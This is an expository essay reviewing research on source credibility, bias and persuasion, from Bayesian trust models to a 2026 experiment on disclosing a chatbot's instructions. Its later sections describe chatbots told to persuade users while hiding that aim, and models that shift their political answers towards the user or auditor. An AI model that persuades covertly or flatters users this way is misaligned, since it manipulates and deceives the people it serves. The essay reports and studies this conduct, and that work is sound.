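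Collins and colleagues tested which model describes people better. Participants rated a claim, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, then rated it again after learning that either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict had made it. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliable sources raised belief by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered it by 0.72. In a repeat with different participants, the rise was 2.23 and the fall was 1.73. Under Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source should at worst have had no effect, so the results favour Olsson and Angere's model. Similarly, in the 2024 study by Oktar and colleagues, a stranger's recommendation could push ratings of the card below neutral. In separate groups, Collins and colleagues also found that expected claims made a source seem more reliable. Unexpected claims made it seem less reliable in the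 first experiment, but the repeat was inconclusive on this point.

A single measure of reliability doesn't show why a source is unreliable. Someone who hears a drug addict praise valium may think that the addict knows no medicine, or that he has his own reasons for praising it. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) uses a Bayesian model that treats expertise and trustworthiness separately, and reports that people's ratings of how convincing an expert's claim was broadly matched the model's predictions.

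*Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) also separates knowledge from helpfulness, in a model of how children learn words. In the model, an informant who knows an object's name has the right belief about it, and one who doesn't know has a belief picked at random. A helpful informant tends to say what they believe, and an unhelpful one tends to say something else. The child starts with expectations about both knowledge and helpfulness, and revises them while learning the word. Models with only one of the two could not account for the results of four earlier experiments.

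Four-year-olds behaved as if they expected informants to be knowledgeable and helpful slightly more often than not (0.6 for each, on a scale from 0 to 1). Three-year-olds behaved as if they expected more helpfulness (the best-fitting value was 0.9) and held that expectation more firmly. That would explain why the three-year-olds in Mascaro and Sperber's study went on believing a puppet after hearing that he was a "big liar", though Shafto and colleagues point out that the children may not have known what "liar" means. Eaves later applied this kind of model to a wider range of ages and found that children's reasoning about intent developed clearly, while their reasoning about knowledge hardly changed.

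Adults also tend to start by assuming that a source means to help. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, had people guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues. Some providers gave helpful clues, some picked clues at random, and some chose clues that were true but misleading. Participants learned efficiently from the helpful providers. They usually noticed when a provider was unhelpful, but struggled to work out how the misleading ones chose their clues. Without explicit feedback, they assumed that providers meant to help, and even with it they adjusted less than they should have. They also had trouble with the random clues, which nobody had chosen to mislead them.

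### A worked example

The numbers below are made up for illustration. The woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a source with no visible motive whether the painkiller is safe for her. She begins with even odds on *p*, the claim that it is safe.

The source knows the answer with probability *k*. If it doesn't know, it asserts *p* half the time. With probability *h* it reports sincerely, and otherwise it has a hidden stake in the painkiller and asserts *p* regardless. Unlike the unhelpful informants in Shafto and colleagues' model, a source with this stake isn't trying to be wrong, and will sometimes be right by luck. The chances of hearing *p* are:

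if *p* is true: *h* × (*k* + (1 − *k*)/2) + (1 − *h*)

if *p* is false: *h* × (1 − *k*)/2 + (1 − *h*)

Because she starts from even odds, her belief in *p* after hearing it should be the first figure divided by the sum of the two.

| Knowledge (*k*) | Sincerity (*h*) | Chance of hearing *p* if true | Chance of hearing *p* if false | Belief in *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 97.5% |
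| 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 85% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9775 | 0.1225 | 88.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.865 | 0.235 | 78.6% |

Suppose she sees no motive and assumes that the source is sincere and almost certainly knows. She ends up 97.5% confident. If the source knows only 70% of the time, the right figure is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15), or 85%, so overrating its knowledge has made her 12.5 percentage points too confident. If there is also a 10% chance of a hidden stake, the right figure is 0.865 / (0.865 + 0.235), or about 79%, so overlooking the stake adds about six points to her overconfidence.

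She expects one such answer in 40 (2.5%) to be wrong, but the true rate is six in 40 (15%) without the possible stake and between eight and nine in 40 (about 21%) with it. If taking the painkiller on a wrong answer would be ten times as bad as the bother of phoning a pharmacist, who can settle the matter, she should phone whenever the chance of error is above 10%. Her low estimate leads her not to phone, although she should with or without the possible stake.

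In this example the mistake about knowledge does more harm, but that depends on the numbers. If the source really knew 95% of the time, a 15% chance of a hidden stake would be enough to lower the right figure to 85%.

Overrating the source's knowledge would mislead her about either answer, but overlooking the stake misleads her only when the source calls the painkiller safe. A source with a stake in the painkiller never calls it unsafe, so if she hears that it is unsafe, she can rule the stake out. She should then be 85% confident that it is unsafe when *k* is 0.7, whatever the value of *h*.

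A second opinion helps much more with ignorance than with a shared stake. Suppose two sources each know whether *p* is true 70% of the time and otherwise guess, with even odds and independently of each other. Both assert *p*. If both are certainly sincere, a listener who started at 50% should raise her belief in *p* to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the same company is behind both sources and would have them assert *p* whether or not it is true. The probability of hearing *p* twice is then 0.9 × 0.85² + 0.1 = 0.750 if *p* is true and 0.9 × 0.15² + 0.1 = 0.120 if it is false. Her belief should rise to only 86%, barely above the 85% that one sincere source would justify.

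## Biased knowledge and biased reporting as explanations of a message

A stake is only one reason a message may misrepresent the facts. A herbalist who sincerely distrusts factory-made medicines may call a painkiller dangerous without earning anything by it. A dinner guest who dislikes the soup may praise it because the cook is listening. An audience expects a *knowledge bias* when it believes that the communicator's own view of the facts is distorted, as in the herbalist's case. It expects a *reporting bias* when it believes that the communicator is unwilling to report that view accurately, as in the guest's case.

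In the 1970s, the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken based an account of persuasion on the distinction between biased knowledge and biased reporting. They proposed that people ask why a communicator took a position and are more easily persuaded when the best explanation seems to be that the facts support it.

### From expectation to opinion

Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, breaks the process into steps.

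1. Before the message, the audience forms an expectation from what it knows about the communicator and the occasion.
2. After the message, it infers what caused the communicator to take that position. The cause might be the communicator's background, pressure from the situation, or the facts.
3. It uses this inference to judge whether the communicator is biased.
4. It changes its opinion more if the communicator seems unbiased.

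People may expect a communicator to take a certain side or to give arguments of a certain quality. In examples from Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), they might expect a Republican legislator to favour tax cuts, and a car salesperson to list many good points about a new car.

The psychologist Harold Kelley described this causal inference with two principles. Under the discounting principle, an informal version of explaining away, a message that fits an expected bias is weaker evidence about the facts. Under the augmentation principle, a message that goes against an expected bias is stronger evidence, because something must have outweighed the bias. If the herbalist says the painkiller is safe, people have more reason to believe it than if they knew nothing about the herbalist's views.

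### The candidate and the polluted river

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tested the account on 355 undergraduates in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). The students read about a small town whose main employer had to change how it disposed of its waste. Major changes might put the company in financial trouble, but gradual ones might leave the river permanently polluted. The researchers described the dispute so that students would start out neutral.

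The students then read part of a campaign speech by a lawyer who was running for mayor. He always took the pro-environment side, but the information students had led some to expect that side and others to expect the opposite.

| Bias suggested | Speech confirms the expectation | Speech disconfirms the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge bias** | The lawyer used to work with environmental interests | The lawyer used to work with industry |
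| **Reporting bias** | He is addressing environmentalists and businesspeople who depend on tourism | He is addressing the company's workers |

The lawyer was more persuasive when his speech went against the bias the students expected, whether in his knowledge or in his reporting. When he had an environmental background, they considered him sincere but thought he saw the issue one-sidedly. He seemed insincere and manipulative only when he told an audience what it wanted to hear.

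These judgements correspond roughly to the two checks. Suspected reporting bias is a reason to doubt a speaker's benevolence, while suspected knowledge bias is a reason to doubt only his competence on the topic.

However, the study lacked evidence for one part of the explanation. If students attributed a surprising speech to the facts, they should have rated the facts as a greater influence on the lawyer when he surprised them. Wood reports that these ratings did not differ and suspects that the wording of the question was the reason.

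### How well the steps hold together

In her thesis, Wood asked about "factual evidence" instead of "facts". 288 female students read an interview in which "Jim H." said whether the university should restrict pornography on campus. He always opposed the reader's view. Some had first read that he strongly supported or strongly opposed free speech, which made his position on pornography either predictable or surprising. A control group learned nothing about his background.

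Another 79 students rated how likely Jim was to take various positions, without seeing which one he took. On a 15-point scale, they gave positions that matched his views on free speech an average of 12.04, and positions that clashed with them 4.1. So the background information created the expectations Wood wanted.

This time, when Jim surprised participants, they rated factual evidence as a greater influence on him and thought him less biased. They considered him equally sincere in all conditions, which makes sense if they suspected only a knowledge bias. The effect on their opinions was weaker. Jim changed more minds when he disconfirmed expectations than when he confirmed them, but the overall difference between the three groups was only marginally significant (F = 2.57). If the groups did not differ, chance would produce a result at least this large about 8% of the time.

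Wood then used path analysis, a series of regressions that estimate how strongly each step predicts the next. Among participants whom Jim had surprised, those who attributed his position to factual evidence tended to see him as less biased (standardised coefficient 0.24), and those who saw him as less biased tended to change their opinions more (0.40). Remembering more of his arguments also predicted more opinion change (0.32). Perceived bias and memory together accounted for 21% of the variation in these participants' opinion change, compared with 10% among participants whose expectations Jim had confirmed.

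These figures fit the proposed order of steps but don't establish it. Participants answered the questions about causes, bias and their new opinions after reading the interview. Someone convinced by the arguments could have decided afterwards that Jim must be unbiased, which would produce similar correlations.

Participants whom Jim surprised also remembered fewer of his arguments than the control group. Wood suggests they had a good reason to believe him and so didn't need to study what he said. Chaiken (1980) likewise argues that audiences may accept a conclusion because of who is speaking, without working through the arguments. This shortcut probably depends on how much the topic matters to the audience. Wood's participants didn't consider the pornography issue important. An earlier study by Eagly and Chaiken used topics that concerned students more, such as their job prospects, and found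 that people remembered more when the communicator surprised them.

Wood and Eagly developed this work in a 1981 article, *Stages in the Analysis of Persuasive Messages*, which covers both how people understand a message and how they explain it.

### Honest but biased

Persuasion researchers have often treated bias as a form of untrustworthiness, although the students who thought the lawyer was sincere but one-sided distinguished the two. Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty (2020) also separate them in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, defining a biased source as one with a skewed perspective and an untrustworthy source as a dishonest one. In their experiments, sources that seemed biased lost credibility even after the researchers controlled for how dishonest, inexpert or unlikeable the sources seemed.

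In another 2020 article, on sources that switch sides, Wallace and colleagues argue that people expect a biased source to stick to one side, while a dishonest source might say anything. A change of position is therefore more surprising from a biased source, and can be more persuasive because people assume there was a good reason for it.

Evidence of sincerity therefore does not protect a listener from a knowledge bias, since the herbalist believes what they say. A listener who knows which way the herbalist is biased can give less weight to their warnings about factory-made medicines and more weight to their reassurances about them.

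### When the audience expects neither bias

The attribution account seems to predict that an audience will attribute a message to the facts when the source has no visible motive. If the audience knows of nothing in the source's background or situation that would explain the message, the facts are the only cause left.

The results from Wood's control group, who knew nothing about Jim's background, mostly go against the prediction. Their ratings of how much factual evidence had influenced him were lower than those of people he had surprised, and no higher than those of people whose expectations he had confirmed. They saw him as about as biased as the people with confirmed expectations did, though they rated him higher on a separate scale of objectivity. Their opinion change did not differ significantly from that of either other group. In an older experiment by Koeske and Crano (1968), which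 Wood cites, people found a communicator who said what they expected slightly less credible than one about whom they had no expectations, but just as persuasive.

The augmentation principle may explain why the control group gave the facts so little credit. Jim could gain extra credibility by overcoming an expected bias, but participants in the control condition expected none. He might still have had reasons they didn't know about. Knowing nothing about a speaker is also different from being told that the speaker is neutral.

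In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979), participants estimated the value of used cars with the help of people who had examined them. These sources were described as friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral, and they varied in how much they knew about cars. The more expert the source, the more its estimate influenced participants.

Like Oktar and colleagues' model of advice, the attribution account barely accounts for honest mistakes. The neighbour who confused two drugs has no leaning and is under no pressure, but his advice didn't come from the facts either. Wood does count limited access to information as a possible origin of knowledge bias, but the audience would have to know that the source's access was limited. A bias usually has a direction, so people can predict what a biased source will say and become suspicious when it says it. They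 can't predict a random mistake this way, so an audience that looks only for bias will find nothing wrong with the mistaken message and may credit it to the facts by default.

### Political slant in language models

People can suspect a language model of either bias when it discusses politics. They may think it learned a one-sided picture from its training text, which would be a knowledge bias. Or they may think the company that made it wants certain things said. That resembles a reporting bias, except that the company is the one unwilling to report the facts.

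Many people see a political slant in AI models' answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. The researchers concealed which model had written each answer, so participants were judging the text and not a company's reputation (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Participants rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. A 2026 Washington Post test found a similar pattern, with ChatGPT giving left-leaning arguments most often and Gemini presenting both left- and right-leaning views (University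 of Michigan School of Information, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*).

There is less evidence about how people explain the slant. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (2024) reports interviews with people who had tried to get biased answers out of chatbots. All of them blamed the training data. Some also blamed how developers design the models, and one mentioned "the biases of whatever company is producing the model". But these people were unusually interested in the subject and were discussing bias in general, not just political slant.

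Both explanations are partly right. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined three families of models that shared no training text, found a political skew in the text for each, and linked it to the models' behaviour. But makers can also intervene. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix, and the next day a new version named low birth rates instead. In Brookings' tests, Grok had moved to the right on one political quiz but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on another.

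Models can also adapt their answers to their audience, as the candidate for mayor seemed to do. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that they shift towards the political views a user states, and *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that their measured political leaning changes with who seems to be asking.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people suspect a slant. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their mind without making up evidence. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four things:

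- a blank screen
- a general warning that AI systems may be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed
- the same warning about training data, plus facts and a photograph suggesting that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favoured that party

After the blank screen, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general warning made no significant difference. The warning about training data reduced the persuasive effect by 23%, and the version that added Altman's politics reduced it by 28%. The gap between the two could be due to chance, so the hint about the maker's politics may have added nothing. Everyone who read about Altman also read about the training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of suspecting the maker. DiGiuseppe and Robison also did not ask participants why they thought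 ChatGPT was slanted.

The group that saw the blank screen resembles Wood's control group, since most of its members had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. Here, however, the source without an expected bias was clearly more persuasive than the source with one, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Wood's study had fewer than 100 people in each of its three groups and would more often than not have missed an effect that small, so its null result is only weak evidence that there is no effect.

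But the participants can't have been following the attribution account closely. Suppose a Democrat who believes that tax cuts pay for themselves has just read that ChatGPT leans to the right. ChatGPT then argues that they don't. A right-wing bias can't explain this argument, so the warning should have made it more convincing. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings reduced persuasion even after taking account of whether a participant's mistaken belief matched their party's position. Participants who had read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were defending their own side.

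## Messages that do not seem meant to persuade

People also resist messages because they notice that somebody wants to change their minds. Persuasive intent is the aim of changing what an audience believes or does, and a speaker can have it without having a stake. A volunteer collecting signatures for a charity is trying to persuade people even if he gains nothing when they sign. According to *Voice Persuades* (2019), listeners who recognise such an attempt often ignore the message or argue against it, so trying to persuade can make a speaker less persuasive.

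The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the *persuasion knowledge model* in 1994. It holds that people gradually learn how advertisers, salespeople and others try to influence them, and use this knowledge alongside what they know about the topic and the speaker. Once they recognise something as a tactic, it means something different to them. A shop assistant's compliment on a coat sounds like an opinion until the customer hears the assistant say the same thing to everyone. She may still buy the coat if she decides that the assistant is just doing his job and that it suits her anyway. But people use persuasion knowledge only when something prompts them to, so they may treat a message as ordinary information if nothing about it suggests an attempt to persuade.

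Noticing a speaker's intent is useful even when everything the speaker says is true. Suppose there are ten findings about a new bus scheme. Seven of them support the scheme if it is good, but only three do if it is bad. A resident who thinks these equally likely meets a man who has read all ten findings. The man mentions two, and both support the scheme. If he picked them at random, the chance that both would be supportive was 47% (7/10 × 6/9) for a good scheme and 7% (3/10 × 2/9) for a bad one. In that case, the resident should be 87.5% confident that the scheme is good.

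A campaigner who mentions only supportive findings could have found two in either case, so hearing them from him should leave her estimate at 50%, even though he hasn't lied. If she thinks there is an even chance that the man is a campaigner, her estimate should be 58%.

### The overheard graduate students

Someone who overhears a conversation has reason to think the speakers didn't choose their words to influence her. Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger tested whether this makes a message more persuasive in *The effectiveness of "overheard" persuasive communications* (1962). They took Stanford students on a tour of the psychology laboratory and invited them to try "blind listening", supposedly a technique for analysing group behaviour, on graduate students in the next room. They told half the participants that the graduate students knew about the listeners, and led the other half to believe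 that the graduate students didn't know.

In fact, everyone heard the same six-minute recording. The speakers said it was a misconception that smoking causes lung cancer, described studies that did not exist, and suggested that smoking might be good for people because it releases tension. A week later, a second experimenter gave the participants a questionnaire, supposedly from the National Institutes of Health, with four questions about smoking and cancer. Participants who thought the speakers were unaware of them had moved further towards the speakers' view. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan suggests that these participants had no reason to think the speakers were altering what they said.

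Because the words were identical, the difference can't have come from better arguments. It also didn't come from the graduate students' interests, since they had nothing to gain from persuading anyone in either condition. The conditions differed in whether the students could have been tailoring their remarks to the listeners, which would be a reporting bias. The fact that they didn't know about the listeners was no evidence that they knew anything about cancer, and their main claim was false. So removing the sign of persuasive intent left participants further from the truth.

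Overhearing a message made it more persuasive only for listeners who were personally involved in the issue and welcomed the conclusion. With the cancer recording, these were the smokers. In a follow-up, *Ineffectiveness of "overheard" counterpropaganda*, Brock and Becker (1965) found that overhearing did not make an unwelcome message more persuasive.

Discounting alone doesn't explain these limits. In the bus example, two findings picked at random are good evidence whether or not the resident wants the scheme. The smokers may have been hoping for a reason to believe the recording and found one in the speakers' apparent candour. Non-smokers may not have cared enough to wonder about the speakers' motives. People who dislike a conclusion can still reject it because it clashes with what they already believe, however candid the speaker seems.

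There is little research on overhearing, and apparently no modern direct replication of Walster and Festinger's experiment. The nearest later test is in *Persuasion through overheard communication by life-like agents*, by Suzuki and Yamada (2004). On a shopping website, they compared one animated character that addressed the visitor with two characters, one of which persuaded the other while the visitor watched. The results suggested that the overheard version could make visitors more likely to buy. But those visitors also saw the second character being persuaded, which might have influenced them whether or not the conversation seemed private.

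Advertisers evidently believe in the effect. Macmillan's textbook mentions commercials staged as private conversations, and paid reviewers who add typing errors to look like ordinary customers. Advertisers' use of the technique isn't evidence that it works. Walster and Festinger's design was clever, but a few experiments from the 1960s with such restricted results make the effect plausible rather than established.

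### What a warning does

Researchers have much more thoroughly studied the opposite case, in which people learn in advance that a persuasive message is coming. Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed* (2003) reports two meta-analyses of experiments on such warnings, one of opinions measured after the warning but before the message, and the other of opinions measured after the message. All the messages opposed what participants already thought. In the table, a positive *d* means that warned people were closer to the message's position than the comparison group.

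| When researchers measured opinions | Comparison group | Number of studies | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | People without a warning | 20 | 0.37 |
| After the message | People who heard it without a warning | 17 | −0.38 |
| After the message | People with neither warning nor message | 7 | 0.21 |

The positive effect before the message is surprising because people moved towards a position that nobody had yet argued for. Wood and Quinn think these people were protecting their self-image, since someone who expects to be persuaded can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing beforehand. This would explain why people moved a lot when they expected to hear from an expert (0.71) but not from a peer (−0.04). When the experimenters said that the message was cancelled, the difference between warned and unwarned people almost disappeared (0.08).

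People who had been warned resisted the message more once they heard it, though they still ended up somewhat closer to its position than people who had heard nothing. Their resistance depended heavily on whether the topic affected them. In six experiments that varied how involving the topic was, the warning's average effect was −0.92 for involving topics and −0.01 for less involving ones. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1979), for example, gave students a message about a change in university policy. Warnings had a large effect when the change was due soon (−1.32) and little effect when it was years away (−0.17).

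Resistance also seems to require thought. It was strong (−0.64) in three studies where researchers asked people to list their thoughts between the warning and the message. In three others, where researchers distracted people during that interval, the warning had no significant effect.

However, people may not have been responding to persuasive intent in particular. Warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade had an effect of −0.45, and warnings that mentioned only the topic and the speaker's position had an effect of −0.42. Knowing the speaker's position may be enough for people to rehearse their own arguments, without judging the speaker's goodwill. But people who learn that somebody is about to argue against their view can probably guess that the aim is to persuade them. The similar figures are also evidence against *reactance*, the theory that people resist because they resent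 a threat to their freedom to decide. If that theory were right, an explicit statement of intent should have provoked the most resistance.

The evidence on forewarning is stronger than the evidence on overhearing. Of the 17 results for opinions measured after the message, 16 were in the direction of resistance, and published and unpublished studies did not differ significantly. But the experiments were small, averaging 95 participants, and their results varied widely. Two from 1992 produced effects of about −1.5. Without these and one other outlier, the average effect shrinks slightly, to −0.34.

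Both sets of results suggest that persuasive intent matters mainly to listeners with a personal interest in the topic. Warnings made unwelcome messages less persuasive, but overhearing such messages didn't make them more persuasive. These findings may not really conflict. An ordinary remark carries at most a faint sign of persuasive intent, so removing it might change little, whereas an announcement that somebody is about to argue against you is hard to ignore.

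### A chatbot that disclosed its instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether it matters more to tell people what a source is or what it is trying to do. They recruited 1,500 UK adults in late July 2026. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a 0-to-100 scale, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then rated the policy again. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign.

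The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to persuade the user with facts, evidence and expert opinion, and not to reveal this goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the instructions and most of the policies' wording from an earlier experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, and chose policies on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive. Their server never sent the chatbot information about which group a participant was in, so the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure.

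| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure** (509 people) | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| **AI label** (494 people) | A card and a permanent banner saying that they were talking to an AI chatbot | 13.1 points |
| **AI label, aim and instructions** (497 people) | The same card, with the chatbot's aim and instructions added, and a banner saying it was "instructed to change your opinion" | 6.3 points |

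The third group's card named the position the chatbot would argue for, said that the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose, and quoted the main instructions word for word. Both disclosure groups had to stay on the page with the card for at least ten seconds.

After allowing for participants' initial opinions, the AI label made a difference of only 0.06 points. The researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. Adding the aim and instructions to the label reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

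People who read the fuller disclosure argued with the chatbot more. On seven-point scales, they rated themselves about half a point higher for looking for flaws and thinking of counterarguments than people who saw only the AI label, and they found the conversation more manipulative. In their messages, 15.5% openly disagreed at least once, compared with 7.5% of the label-only group. But they were not significantly angrier, and anger was low in every group. Like the meta-analysis of forewarning, these results suggest that people resisted by thinking critically, not because they resented the pressure. Those who read the fuller disclosure also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and were more willing to penalise organisations that used them.

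The fuller disclosure gave people a reason to doubt the chatbot's benevolence, specifically whether it was there to inform them, and the chatbot's influence fell by half. Nothing in the disclosure suggested that the chatbot lacked competence, and it even promised facts, data and expert opinions.

The disclosure also didn't mention payment or profit, which suggests that people can become wary when they learn a source's aim, even if they don't learn who gains. But participants knew that a campaign was involved and might have assumed it had something to gain. The instruction to hide the goal is also itself a sign of dishonesty.

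### How far the result reaches

Only the fuller of the two disclosures told people something new, so the comparison between them was uneven. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had talked to, 98% to 99% in every group said an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore shows that a label has little effect when people already know they are talking to a chatbot, not that people are indifferent to whether a source is a machine.

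Other evidence does suggest that the source's identity matters little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a written message about a public policy. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Readers can't easily tell who wrote a short text, so those who saw a label probably learned something from it, and 94.6% of them believed it. Yet the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was. However, both labels mentioned expertise, which may have removed one reason to treat them differently. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite work by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which dialogues were about as persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human.

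As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge, the fuller disclosure revealed the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Some participants were evidently suspicious without any disclosure. When asked after the conversation whether they had been aware of an attempt to persuade them, people in the group without a label averaged about 4.6 on a seven-point scale. The fuller disclosure raised this by only about 0.6. Perhaps knowing the aim beforehand helped people prepare, as the forewarning studies would suggest, while those without a disclosure worked it out too late or only when asked. Or the instruction to hide the aim may have shocked people more than the aim itself.

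Warnings seem to work even when they don't reveal a particular chatbot's instructions or tell people that it is hiding something. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 participants, in which general warnings reduced the change in attitudes and beliefs by 45.9%. In the second experiment, a general warning and a more specific one had similar effects, though the general warning's effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

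By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a general warning about bias in AI systems made no significant difference. A warning that a chatbot may be trying to persuade people might work better because it is about what the chatbot is doing in the conversation, whereas after a warning about bias, people must still guess whether and how the bias matters there. But the two studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

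Disclosure doesn't always have such a large effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warnings about sycophancy can change what people think of a chatbot without making its advice less influential. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot instructed to persuade had a persuasion rate of about 61%, and a "Sponsored" label combined with a briefing about promoted products lowered this only to 55.5%. When the researchers instead instructed the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent, the rate fell to 40.7%. Hiding the intent should by itself have raised the rate. The most likely explanation is that a chatbot trying to be subtle also promotes the products less forcefully, and this reduces persuasion more than avoiding suspicion increases it. Walster and Festinger's experiment didn't have this trade-off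 because it used the same recording in both conditions.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one persuasive strategy, on policies chosen because people were likely to change their minds about them. The disclosure reduced persuasion by a similar amount for the more and the less persuadable half of those policies. Only 79% of the third group correctly remembered the disclosure afterwards. The researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who remembered it because they had seen it. They point out that people may stop noticing disclosures that they see every day. Participants also had to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas someone who reads such a disclosure in real life can leave.

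Less persuasion is not necessarily better, because people who discounted the chatbot's facts ended up worse informed if those facts were true and representative. Some caution is justified, though. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions of this kind made GPT-4o less accurate, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under other instructions. Accurate claims can also be one-sided, as in the bus example. Participants who read the full disclosure still moved 6.3 points, and the experiment can't show whether they discounted the chatbot's arguments too much or too little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments and other institutions might want to inform the public with persuasive chatbots, and that disclosing the aim would make those chatbots less effective too.

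European law currently emphasizes what a chatbot is more than what it is for. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, but it doesn't cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose that people must also be told a chatbot's intent and instructions. They would make these disclosures binding and open to audit, because whoever deploys a chatbot could otherwise misreport its purpose.

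## Sources that serve someone else's hidden interest

Users of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot couldn't know the aim of the campaign behind it until the researchers told them. The same problem arises whenever a sponsor, employer or manufacturer has a stake in a message that someone else delivers.

Suppose a drug company pays for a hospital training course, and a nurse who took the course recommends the company's painkiller. She believes what she says and earns nothing by saying it. A patient who watched her face, questioned her or looked into her finances would find nothing wrong, because the company influenced what she learned. Her knowledge bias comes from the company's reporting bias.

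A sponsor can skew the opinions an audience hears without changing any expert's mind. If a hundred nutritionists disagree about a sweetener, its manufacturer can pay for lecture tours by the ten who like it most. Every lecturer is sincere, but audiences hear an unrepresentative sample of expert opinion.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, argues that most people imagine a professional with a conflict of interest lies on purpose, whereas research suggests that the bias is more often unintentional. Patients accept that conflicts might affect doctors in general, but few can imagine it of their own doctor. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 stock analysts who followed it still rated it "Buy" or "Strong Buy". Enron had paid investment banks $323 million in underwriting fees since 1986. Some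 analysts may have lied to protect their employers' business and others may have believed their own ratings, but investors couldn't have told which from the ratings.

### Paid articles that look like news

Native advertising is paid content that resembles the articles around it. A label is supposed to reveal the sponsor, but readers often miss it. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition*, showed 800 American adults an article about mobile banking on a news site's page. Most saw it labelled as paid content from Bank of America or an unnamed partner. The rest saw it with a reporter's byline and an ordinary display advertisement.

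The researchers then asked whether the page had contained any advertising, and where. Only 9% of those who saw a labelled version recognised that the article itself was an advertisement. The figure was 3.4% when the label said "partner content", 9.8% for wording such as "sponsored content", and 12% for wording such as "paid advertisement from" the bank. It was 11% for a large label on a red background and 5.5% for small grey text. These figures may be a little low, because some readers may have thought the question was only about display advertisements.

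Readers who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. Those who recognised it were also younger and better educated, so they may have been more critical to begin with. Readers who missed the label found the publisher about as credible as readers of the version with a byline did (4.39), as one would expect if they had learned nothing from the label.

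### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what happens when people learn of an adviser's stake.

In one experiment, 147 students played the role of adviser or estimator. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for each. Estimators received a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their own estimate was. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one group estimators could read about this incentive in a note in large bold type under the suggestion. Advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, and the gap between that estimate and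 their suggestion shows how far they exaggerated.

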